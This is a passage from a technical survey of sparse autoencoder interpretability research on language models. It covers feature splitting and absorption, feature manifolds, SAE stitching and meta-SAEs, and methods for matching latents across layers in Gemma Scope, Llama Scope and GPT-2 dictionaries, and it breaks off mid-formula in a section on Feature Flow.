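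1. At first, one latent detects and writes $\mathbf{s}$, and another detects and writes $\mathbf{w}$. On "sun" only the S latent fires. On "short" both fire.
2. Training adds $\mathbf{s}$ to the decoder direction of the "short" latent, which can now produce $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ on its own.
3. Training subtracts $\mathbf{w}$ from the encoder direction of the S latent. On "sun" it still computes 1, but on "short" it computes 1 − 1 = 0 and stays silent.

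The reconstruction is as good as before, with one active latent on "short" instead of two. Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily along this path. If $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), the average sum of activations is

$$p_{\text{short}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other S words}},$$

which shrinks as $\delta$ grows, provided that "short" ever occurs. The proof uses a penalty on the sum of activations. Gemma Scope's penalty counts active latents instead, so there the saving arrives only when the S latent switches off completely.

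The team also trained small dictionaries on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own clean latent. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. If the strength of the broader concept varied, its latent sometimes kept firing weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one example, which they call partial absorption. Absorption also appeared when the narrower concept occurred alone 5 per cent of the time, so it doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

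In a Gemma Scope dictionary of width 16,384 at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to find the model's own "starts with S" direction. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". That effect disappeared when the team first removed the probe direction from the latent.

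Splitting and absorption affect the labels differently. In a layer-0 dictionary, the same team found "starts with L" split between latent 7112, for lowercase, and latent 7657, for uppercase. An explainer can describe both accurately, and the labels would be similar enough for a search to find the pair. With absorption, the explainer works from passages on which latent 6510 fires, so it labels the latent "words starting with S" and omits the exception, "short". It labels latent 1085 "short" and omits the first letter, so neither label shows that the two latents share a concept.

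Absorption can also hide a match between two dictionaries. Suppose a narrow dictionary's S latent fires on 100 common words, but a wider dictionary's S latent fires on only 70 of them because latents for the other 30 have absorbed the concept. The Jaccard similarity of the two S latents is 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. In the idealised example, however, the S latent's decoder direction is unchanged, so comparing directions would still match the two.

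### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues chose first letters as their concept because every word has a known right answer. They gave the model a few solved examples followed by prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", and trained probes on 80 per cent of the words and tested them on the rest. For each letter, they looked for the latent or latents that best identified it. They counted an additional latent as a split if including it raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

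Next they took words for which the probe identified the letter correctly but none of the letter's latents activated. They counted a case of absorption if another latent affected the model's answer clearly more than any other did and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

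The metric detected absorption in every dictionary tested. These were the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries of width 16K and 65K for Gemma 2 2B, and dictionaries trained for the study on two other small models. The rate of absorption rose with width and sparsity, and showed no obvious pattern by layer.

Neuronpedia gives a mean full absorption score of 0.08 for the layer-12 dictionary with 16,384 latents. If the score follows the definition above, the letter's own latents miss about one word in twelve because another latent fires instead. The same page gives an average of 1.16 split latents per letter, or about 30 for the 26 letters, so ordinary splitting adds few labels for first letters at this width. Absorption increases with width, so the score probably understates the rate in wider dictionaries.

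The measure is also conservative, because it misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb a concept together. Chanin and colleagues could apply their version only up to layer 17. After that, attention moves the spelling information to the position where the model answers, so switching off latents on the original word has little effect. First letters are also an unusual concept, because every word has one and latents for thousands of specific words could therefore absorb it.

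### When splitting and absorption are optimal

In Dorrell's 2026 theory, splitting and absorption are two solutions to the same problem. For an idealised dictionary with a penalty on the sum of activations, the theory gives conditions that must hold if no small change can lower the loss. One condition is that, on the tokens where a given latent is inactive, the other latents must still vary over a wide enough range. The required range depends on the angles between the decoder directions.

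A strict hierarchy fails this condition. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, some small change will lower the loss unless the two latents point in exactly the same direction. The dictionary can replace the hierarchy with non-overlapping categories in two ways. It can have one latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, which is splitting. Or the "dog" latent can stop firing on labradors and become a latent for all the remaining dogs, which is absorption.

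Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops. When two latents are active on the same token, their activations sum to more than the activation of one latent that points along the token's activation vector (2 compared with 1.41 in the colour-shape example). With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data, measured from the decoder's bias vector, apart from errors too small to be worth a penalty. A language model's activations rarely repeat a direction exactly, so the limit is close to one latent per token. If this also holds for real dictionaries, the number of latents doesn't settle at the number of concepts at any width.

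Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text like the training data, he found no violations among about 14 million pairs of the 3,700 latents that fired often enough. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be hierarchies. For example, one latent for French loanwords fired widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent did. Two latents that look independent on English web text can therefore look like parent and child on other text, so the choice of text can affect any count based on how latents fire.

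The theory is a limited guide to these suites because its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope used exactly this penalty in training. Real dictionaries also contain parent and child latents that fire together, as O'Neill and colleagues' feature families show. Those hierarchies may be too loose for the condition to exclude, or training may stop before it reaches the optimum.

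The same theory explains a kind of duplication that doesn't depend on a wide dictionary. Dorrell cites earlier work on Gemma 2 in which latents active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens formed pairs with opposite decoder directions. Activations can't be negative, so a quantity that is nearly always present needs one latent for its high values and another for its low ones. Each pair has a cosine similarity close to −1, so a search for similar directions would rank these pairs at the bottom.

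### Concepts that vary along a range

Some concepts vary continuously instead of being either present or absent. The time of year, for instance, also returns to its starting point, so a model might represent it as a circle instead of a single direction. Interpretability researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on the points of a circle and found that together the latents covered the circle, each firing on its own arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, and the improvement levelled off only after the circle had dozens of latents.

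If the latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0 with 4 latents, 0.71 with 8 and 0.97 with 24. Grouping latents by linking any pair with a similarity above 0.9 would count the 8 latents as eight concepts. It would count the 24 as one, because each latent links to the next all the way around the circle, even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

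Michaud and colleagues were more concerned about the concepts that tiling might crowd out. In their model, the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that additional latents keep bringing small gains for a long time. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of width $N$ finds grows as

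$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

which is slower than $N$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary 64 times as wide would find only about 21 times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was continuous, yet a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts.

This shows what could happen, but Michaud and colleagues don't know $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for real models, and they leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In their own experiments, the dictionaries did not tile the manifold when the artificial data varied in strength as well as position, and the loss levelled off early. If concepts in language models vary in strength too, tiling may account for few of the labels in either suite.

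### Llama Scope's 36 latents about threats to humanity

He et al. examined splitting in Llama Scope through one cluster of latents in the residual stream at layer 15. They began with a latent in the dictionary of width 32,768 that fires on major historical events, particularly harmful ones. They collected the latents with the most similar decoder directions: six from that dictionary, 24 from the one four times as wide, and six from a comparison dictionary they had trained with an ordinary ReLU and sparsity penalty. GPT-4o's descriptions of the 36 latents shared a theme of wars, pandemics, natural disasters and similar events. On a two-dimensional map of their directions, they formed smaller groups, such as large-scale wars, climate change and financial crises.

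The lowest cosine similarity within the cluster is 0.28. To judge whether that is high, He and colleagues asked how similar random directions would be. For $F$ random directions in a space of $D$ dimensions, the chance that any pair has a cosine similarity above

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}$$

is only about $2/F$. Llama-3.1-8B has $D = 4{,}096$, which gives 0.174 for the narrower dictionary and 0.186 for the wider one. These are generous bounds. When the team drew random directions by computer, the highest similarities were 0.09 and 0.10.

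So the 36 latents are more alike than random directions would be, but this is a weak result because He and colleagues selected them for their similarity to one latent. Directions in a trained dictionary also aren't random, and latents for unrelated concepts may share some common component of the activations. Pairs of latents with unrelated labels from the same dictionaries would make a better control. A cosine similarity of 0.28 is also far from a duplicate, and is lower than the 0.5 between "red squares" and "red circles". He and colleagues caution that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning.

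The labels are better evidence of splitting than the size of the cluster, which is no evidence at all because the team chose the numbers 6, 6 and 24 in advance and would have obtained 36 latents from any starting point. The labels show that one wide dictionary can contain two dozen latents on a single broad theme, many of which a reader would accept as different subjects, such as pandemics and financial crises. A single cluster around a hand-picked latent can't show how many of the other 131,000 latents have such neighbours, or how close those neighbours usually are.

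Llama Scope uses the same cluster to argue that wider dictionaries learn new concepts as well as combinations of old ones. The wide dictionary has a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller dictionaries concerns historical movements in general. But splitting would also produce a specific latent in a wide dictionary with a general counterpart in a narrow one. The narrow dictionary might also represent Brexit by combining latents for Britain, the European Union and referendums, none of which need closely resemble the Brexit latent. Checking whether the concept is new requires a direct test, such as adding the latent to the narrow dictionary to see whether reconstruction improves (SAE stitching) or trying to break its direction into simpler parts (a meta-SAE).

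## Telling new latents from restated ones in a wider dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed the two tests needed for the Brexit example, SAE stitching and meta-SAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

Stitching moves latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one trained on the same activations, which works because a dictionary's output is a sum of separate contributions. To insert latent $i$ from the wide dictionary, keep its encoder and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as they are and add what it contributes to the narrow dictionary's reconstruction:

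$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{narrow}} + f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Then compare the mean squared error over many tokens before and after. If the error falls, the latent is novel: it supplies something that the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already supplied most of it. Leask and colleagues call latents of this second kind "reconstruction latents", and "restated" is a plainer name for them. (The full method also mixes the two dictionaries' bias vectors, but these were so similar that exchanging them made almost no difference.)

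Adding information can raise the error because the narrow dictionary's latents keep firing as before. Suppose the true contribution along $\mathbf{d}_i$ on some token is 2, and the inserted latent supplies exactly 2.

| Narrow dictionary already supplies | Total after insertion | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
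| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A latent counts as restated if the narrow dictionary covers more than half of its contribution, and as new if it covers less. If the dictionary covers three quarters, the latent counts as restated even though a quarter of its contribution is new.

### The cosine shortcut

Testing every combination of latents this way would take too much computation. Instead, for each latent in the wider dictionary, Leask and colleagues find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrow dictionary. They count the latent as novel if this similarity is below a threshold and as restated if it is above. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploring the data for each.

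In an earlier Alignment Forum post on the method, Bussmann and Leask checked the shortcut against the true effect by inserting each of the 1,536 latents from one GPT-2 dictionary, one at a time, into a dictionary of width 768.

| Highest cosine similarity | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 ("restated") | 281 | 598 | 879 |
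| Total | 909 | 627 | 1,536 |

The shortcut gives the right answer for 80 per cent of the latents, but its mistakes are lopsided. When it classes a latent as novel, it is right 96 per cent of the time, and when it classes one as restated, only 68 per cent. By the shortcut, 43 per cent of the wider dictionary is new. By the direct test, 59 per cent is. (The post's summary gives 35 per cent, which matches neither.)

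Some cases are clear. In the wider dictionary, a latent for the word "with" has a counterpart in the narrow dictionary at a cosine similarity of 0.99, while a latent for "make sure" has no counterpart there. Its three nearest neighbours, at 0.30 to 0.35, are latents for suggesting or noting, for words like "surely", and for security. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, and the wider dictionary's is 0.29 higher.

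Bussmann and Leask describe their choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, but a simple calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose $m$ narrow latents, at right angles to one another, share the job of representing a wide latent's direction, and each has a cosine similarity of $\rho$ with it. Together they cover a fraction $m\rho^2$ of its squared length. Inserting the wide latent at full strength then changes the error, in units of that squared length, by

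$$2m\rho^2 - 1 .$$

The change is zero at $\rho = 0.71$ with one narrow latent and at 0.41 with three. Gemma Scope's lower threshold is therefore what one would expect if about three narrow latents are typically involved there. That seems plausible, since the narrow Gemma dictionary has 21 times as many latents as GPT-2's narrowest, but nobody has checked it.

A cosine threshold can label a latent as novel when it only combines concepts the narrow dictionary already has. Suppose the colour-shape example also includes size, so that the narrow dictionary has separate latents for "large", "red" and "square". By the same formula, a wide latent for large red squares has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, so a threshold of 0.7 would label it novel. But the narrow dictionary already reconstructs large red squares perfectly, and inserting the latent would raise the squared error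 from 0 to 3. In the GPT-2 comparison, only 29 latents were mislabelled this way. The number may be higher in wider dictionaries, which have more room for such combinations.

### Swapping restated latents

A restated latent can still replace the narrow latents that it overlaps with. Leask and colleagues draw a graph that joins a narrow latent to a wide one whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a unit, removing its narrow latents and inserting its wide ones. Some groups join one narrow latent to several wide ones, which is feature splitting, while others join several narrow latents to one wide latent, which suggests that it combines them. A tree in which broad latents divide into more specific ones therefore can't fully describe how dictionaries of two widths are related.

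Swaps almost always lower L0, as the sparsity incentive predicts. Their effect on the error is less clear, since the post and the paper's appendix report that a swap usually raises it, while the main text reports that swaps improve it on average. The totals suggest that the swaps reduce error overall. Adding all 657 novel latents to the dictionary of width 768 cuts its error by almost 10 per cent, but the real dictionary of width 1,536 has an error 18 per cent lower. Completing the swaps brings the enlarged dictionary close to the real one, so together they probably account for much of the difference, which would mean the restated latents aren't mere copies.

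### Whether the supply of novel latents runs out

Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 to 98,304 latents. Bussmann and Leask combined these into what they called Frankenstein SAEs. They started with the narrowest dictionary and went through the others in order of width, adding each latent whose cosine similarity with every latent already collected was below 0.7. The sizes of three of these collections give the share of novel latents at each stage.

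| Dictionaries added | Latents in them | Latents kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

The share of latents kept hardly changes as dictionaries get wider, though it should shrink if they were approaching a complete list of concepts. The final collection keeps 40,214 of 97,536 latents and reconstructs activations better than the single dictionary of width 98,304.

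The figure of 40,214 is not a count of concepts. The rule compares new latents only with the existing collection, so two near-copies from the same dictionary can both enter. Combinations of three or more parts can also enter. The collections are much less sparse than ordinary dictionaries. The one with 10,485 latents has an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar width. Novel latents from several widths overlapped enough to over-predict some directions, and Bussmann and Leask had to retrain the decoder to correct this.

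Some latents would look novel even without a change of width. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width, about 6 per cent of latents had no match above 0.7. The unmatched share could be far higher for larger dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that only 30 per cent of features were shared between training runs of a 131K dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

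### The two Gemma Scope widths

For Gemma Scope, Leask and colleagues compared the residual-stream dictionaries of widths 16,384 and 32,768 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents from the wider dictionary tended to lower the narrower one's error when added to it if their similarity to every latent already there was below 0.4. More similar latents tended to raise the error. By adding the first group and swapping the second for their counterparts, they could move smoothly from the narrower dictionary to the wider one. So the wider dictionary contains both new and restated latents, but they don't report how many of each.

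As a rough comparison, doubling the width lowered reconstruction error by 8 per cent in Gemma Scope and by 9 per cent in GPT-2 between widths 12,288 and 24,576. The gains were similar, but they could come from different mixtures of new and restated latents. The experiment also covers only the first step in Gemma Scope's range of widths. Lieberum and colleagues accept that SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture, but they cite Bussmann and Leask's work and earlier work by Anthropic for this. None of the stitched dictionaries came from Llama Scope, so it is still unknown whether its Brexit latent is novel.

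### Breaking a latent into parts

Stitching compares two dictionaries. A meta-SAE examines one, using its decoder directions as training data in place of the language model's activations. It approximates each direction as a sum of a few parts from a much shorter list:

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \sum_k a_{ik}\,\mathbf{m}_k + \mathbf{b},$$

where the $\mathbf{m}_k$ are the parts, or meta-latents, and nearly all of the strengths $a_{ik}$ are zero. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used four per direction on average. With about 21 directions for every meta-latent, it couldn't memorise the directions one by one and had to find parts that many of them share.

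A latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into parts that the team summarises as science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini labelled each part by describing what the latents that use it have in common. Most of these parts relate to facts about Einstein. Absorption could explain the presence of the last one, which relates to the spelling of his name. Other decompositions are harder to interpret, such as that of the latent for the Android operating system, which has parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

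The team tested whether the parts were informative by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking it to pick that latent from five descriptions. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, though, so a general theme such as "sport" would often have been enough to identify the right one.

The parts explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than chance would produce. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of another random direction. But the parts still leave about 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. A direction rebuilt from parts that cover 55 per cent of its squared length has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original, just above the 0.7 threshold for a restated latent.

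The average also doesn't show how the explained variance is distributed across latents. Half the latents might be pure combinations while the other half can't be decomposed at all, or every latent might be about half shared and half unique. In the first case, thousands of labels would be redundant. In the second, the direction for Einstein would include something that no list of his attributes could account for.

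The meta-SAE's parts closely resemble latents from an ordinary dictionary of width 3,072. When Leask and colleagues replaced the parts with the most similar directions from a dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's performance dropped only slightly. Like the stitching result, this is evidence that much of a wide dictionary restates the content of a narrow one. It doesn't show that the narrow latents are more basic, because they may be blends too.

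### Decomposability after changes in training

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same test to Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, and finds them harder to decompose than standard SAEs. Meta-SAEs a quarter of the size of the dictionaries they decomposed explained 55 per cent of the variance for the widest standard dictionaries and 42 per cent for the Matryoshka ones. The amount of shared structure grew with width in the standard dictionaries but stayed roughly constant in the Matryoshka ones. A meta-SAE score therefore depends partly on the training method, not on the language model alone.

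*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained a meta-SAE alongside the main dictionary and penalised latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5 per cent and raised the average score of their labels from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent. Separate latents for "excessively" and "also" replaced a single latent for "too". The gains are fairly small, and the results on Gemma 2 9B come mostly from dictionaries that had not finished training.

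When Levinson made the penalty stronger, reconstruction got much worse and the correlation between latents rose instead of falling. Levinson argues that this happened because some shared directions reflect real structure in the data, and forcing them apart does damage. Levinson also concedes that an Einstein latent may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

### Is there a right width?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They conclude that no single dictionary width gives such a set. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and they note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

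The evidence for incompleteness is the strongest. A latent that lowers the error when inserted adds something the narrow dictionary missed, and most of the latents in the direct GPT-2 test did this. Strictly, this shows only that the narrower dictionary is incomplete. But the share of novel latents held steady at 40 per cent, so a slightly larger dictionary is unlikely to have been enough, and Dorrell's result on unlimited width also suggests this. However, endless splitting comes from the training objective, and as Dorrell points out, a network can represent a hierarchy well even if the dictionary splits it up.

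The case against atomic latents depends on treating any direction with parts as a combination of concepts. That is sometimes right, as with the red squares. But suppose the model represents stop signs with a direction that is partly "red", partly "octagon" and partly a remainder specific to stop signs, which later layers use to predict words about traffic. A meta-SAE would find the first two parts, yet "stop sign" would still be a concept the model uses. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to remove the remainder and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The meta-SAE experiments on GPT-2 measure how well the parts rebuild a direction, not whether the model uses the remainder.

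Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue instead, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, that atomic features exist and that wider dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. Their theory predicts that all larger dictionaries will share many of a small dictionary's features, and that large enough ones will contain both parent and child features. Both predictions held for widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports similar evidence for early layers, where more than 80 per cent of a small dictionary's latents had a counterpart above 0.9 in a larger one. The share was lower in deeper layers.

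These findings conflict with Leask and colleagues' less than they first appear to. A latent that survives at every width is the simplest, one-to-one case of the restated latents that stitching identifies. A stable core of common concepts can coexist with a large remainder of combinations and fragments, and the size of that remainder is what matters for counting labels. The findings also come from embedding models, which produce one vector per text, so they may not carry over to Gemma's and Llama's token-by-token activations.

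*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that if there were an ideal number of latents, a dictionary with fewer would have to omit or mix concepts, and one with more would have to contain unused or redundant latents. The argument is sound but gives no way to find the ideal number. Both faults appear together in the GPT-2 experiments, where the wide dictionary repeats content from the smaller one while still filling gaps in it.

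A cosine threshold also cannot settle which latents are the same. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion to each other, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. In practice, similarity in decoder direction and similarity in firing often agree. Leask and colleagues found that the two were closely related among GPT-2 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The Gemma Scope threshold of 0.4 lies below that range. Raising it to the 0.7 used for GPT-2 would reclassify every Gemma latent between the two values from restated to novel.

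## Matching latents across layers by their weights

Researchers can check whether a latent at layer 20 duplicates one at layer 19 by comparing their decoder directions, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and the coordinates stay the same. Stitching can't show this, since it requires two dictionaries trained on the same activations. Comparing directions needs only the published weights, so researchers don't have to run any text through the model. Of the two methods that work this way, SAE Match pairs all the latents of two dictionaries at once, while Feature Flow finds each latent's nearest neighbour separately.

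### One partner for every latent

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, start from the idea that neighbouring dictionaries contain much the same latents in a different order. Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the decoder directions at one layer and $\mathbf{e}_j$ those at another. SAE Match looks for the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance

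$$\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{e}_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert \mathbf{e}_j \rVert^2 - 2\sum_i \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_{\pi(i)} .$$

Each assignment uses every latent exactly once, so the first two sums are the same for all assignments. If the directions have length 1, the best assignment has the highest total cosine similarity. There are more than $10^{60{,}000}$ ways to match two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The full method also compares encoder weights and biases. Between layers 19 and 20, matching by decoder weights alone worked about as well as the full method, while matching by encoder weights alone did much worse.

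Suppose each layer has three latents, with these cosine similarities:

| | Next layer: downloading | Next layer: legal text | Next layer: recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Legal text | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Web addresses | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Of the six possible assignments, the diagonal one has the highest total, 1.95, and the next best has 1.28. The best assignment therefore pairs "web addresses" with "recipes", which have nothing in common, at a similarity of 0.10. That is barely better than chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.08.

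A more natural reading is that the web-address latent disappeared and the recipe latent appeared. A one-to-one assignment can't represent either event, because it must give every latent a partner. It can't represent a split either. If the next layer had divided "legal text" into "contracts" and "court rulings", only one of them could be matched to "legal text", and the other would have to be matched to a leftover such as "web addresses". The same problem arises in reverse when two latents merge, like the two GPT-2 latents for names containing "Life".

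Forcing every latent into a pair can also break up good pairs. If one latent has similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 to two candidates, and another has similarities of 0.80 and 0.10 to the same two, the first latent is matched to its second-closest candidate because that gives a higher total similarity (0.85 + 0.80 rather than 0.90 + 0.10).

Discarding weak pairs afterwards would correct the recipe match but wouldn't restore the missing half of a split. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some latents don't fit one-to-one matching. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each latent's weight among several partners. In their idealised model of a split, a piece that carries 60 per cent of the original latent's squared activation receives 60 per cent of its weight.

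### Folding in the thresholds

Decoder directions of equal length carry no information about how strongly latents fire. JumpReLU thresholds carry some, and Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold in Gemma Scope rises along with the length of the residual stream. They therefore move each latent's threshold $\theta_i$ into its encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder direction:

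$$\mathbf{w}_i \to \mathbf{w}_i/\theta_i, \qquad b_i \to b_i/\theta_i, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i \to \theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \theta_i \to 1 .$$

This "folding" leaves the dictionary's output unchanged. For example, a latent with a threshold of 4 and an activation of 6 contributes $6\mathbf{d}$. After folding, its activation is 1.5, which exceeds the new threshold of 1, and its decoder vector is $4\mathbf{d}$, so it still contributes $1.5 \times 4\mathbf{d} = 6\mathbf{d}$.

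Folding does change the assignment problem. For the decoder weights, the solver now maximises

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{e}_{\pi(i)}),$$

where $\theta'$ are the thresholds at the second layer. Latents with high thresholds count for more. A pair with thresholds of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 adds 5 to the total, while a pair with thresholds of 2 and a similarity of 0.9 adds only 3.6.

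The team's explanation for why this helps is that folded weights reflect the growth of the stream. But if every threshold doubled from one layer to the next, every term in this sum would double too, and the best assignment would stay the same. For the decoder, then, folding can help only through differences between latents in the same layer. It tends to pair latents with high thresholds with each other, which makes sense if a persistent concept keeps its relative strength. (In the full method, growth also shifts the balance between encoder and decoder weights.)

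The evidence that folding improves the matches is mixed. Folded matching gave a lower squared error, but the team measured that error on folded weights, and folded matching is designed to minimise it. Folding also did better when a language model compared the labels, which is a fairer test. But when Laptev and colleagues tried several variants between layers 14 and 15, folding had almost no effect on which assignment the solver found, except when they included encoder biases. Folding was still useful for converting activation strengths from one layer's scale to the next.

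### How long matched latents stay similar

To match distant layers, SAE Match can compare them directly or chain the matches between adjacent layers. If $P^{A \to B}$ is the reordering that takes layer A to layer B, then

$$P^{A \to C} \approx P^{B \to C} P^{A \to B} .$$

Chaining avoids comparing directions that have rotated far apart, but errors accumulate along the chain. If each link is correct 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, 59 per cent of five-link chains and 21 per cent of fifteen-link chains contain no errors.

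Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on the 16K residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They followed 100 paths across 16 layers and used GPT-4o mini to rate the Neuronpedia labels of matched latents as the same, possibly the same or different, in about 1,600 comparisons. The standard for "same" was loose. One example in the prompt gives the top score to a label about data labelling and classification paired with one about identifiers in a structured format. A "same" rating therefore shows that two labels share a subject, but not necessarily a concept.

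Even so, almost no pairs before layer 10 received that verdict, though the share rose in later layers. The team suspects that many early latents respond to several unrelated things while their labels describe only one. Matched latents in early layers sometimes fired together even when their labels disagreed, which supports this explanation. GPT-2's panic latents were also near-copies with different labels in early layers.

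Uneven sparsity may also contribute. The dictionaries in the test had an L0 of 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. On an average token, at least 82 of the 141 latents active at layer 2 must therefore be matched to latents that are inactive at layer 3. When the team chose dictionaries with more similar L0 values, the matched latents explained more of the variance at the next layer. But L0 stayed between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, and "same" verdicts were still rare there, so uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation. In a separate comparison of five sparsity levels at layers 20 and 21, explained variance peaked at an L0 of about 70.

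To measure persistence, the team matched latents at layers 10, 12 and 20 to latents in every later layer and averaged the judge's verdicts, scored from 1 (different) to 3 (same). Similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers. A concept present from layer 10 to layer 25 could therefore have 16 residual-stream latents, with labels that drift so gradually that latents in adjacent layers look like duplicates but those in layers 10 and 25 don't. The average doesn't show how many latents persist, since a score of 2 could mean that every pair was doubtful or that half were the same and half different.

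Chained matches scored about as well as direct ones for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but the scores diverged as the layers got farther apart. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, tested both weight-based methods against one that uses activations and found that chaining usually lowered their accuracy between distant layers.

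### The layer-skipping test

In their other main test, which used no labels, the team encoded the residual stream after one layer, reordered the activations according to the match, and decoded them with the next layer's dictionary. They then used the result in place of the next layer's real output. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. The damage was smallest on web text, and on code it increased at the last layer.

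The result suggests that matched latents in later layers can largely replace each other. However, the team also ran a control without matching, which skipped the next layer and decoded the activations with the earlier layer's dictionary. SAE Match explained about as much variance as this control in later layers and less in early layers. Much of its success may therefore come from the residual stream changing little between late layers.

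Balagansky and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, where they measured prediction loss and explained variance and traced the first four latents from layer 10 to layer 28. This shows that the method can be used on a second model family, but not whether similarity also lasts about five layers in that model.

### Feature Flow

Laptev and colleagues' method, Feature Flow, doesn't require every latent to have its own partner. For a latent with direction $\mathbf{f}$ in the stream after a layer, they compute

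$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\; \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{d}^{(P)}_k$$

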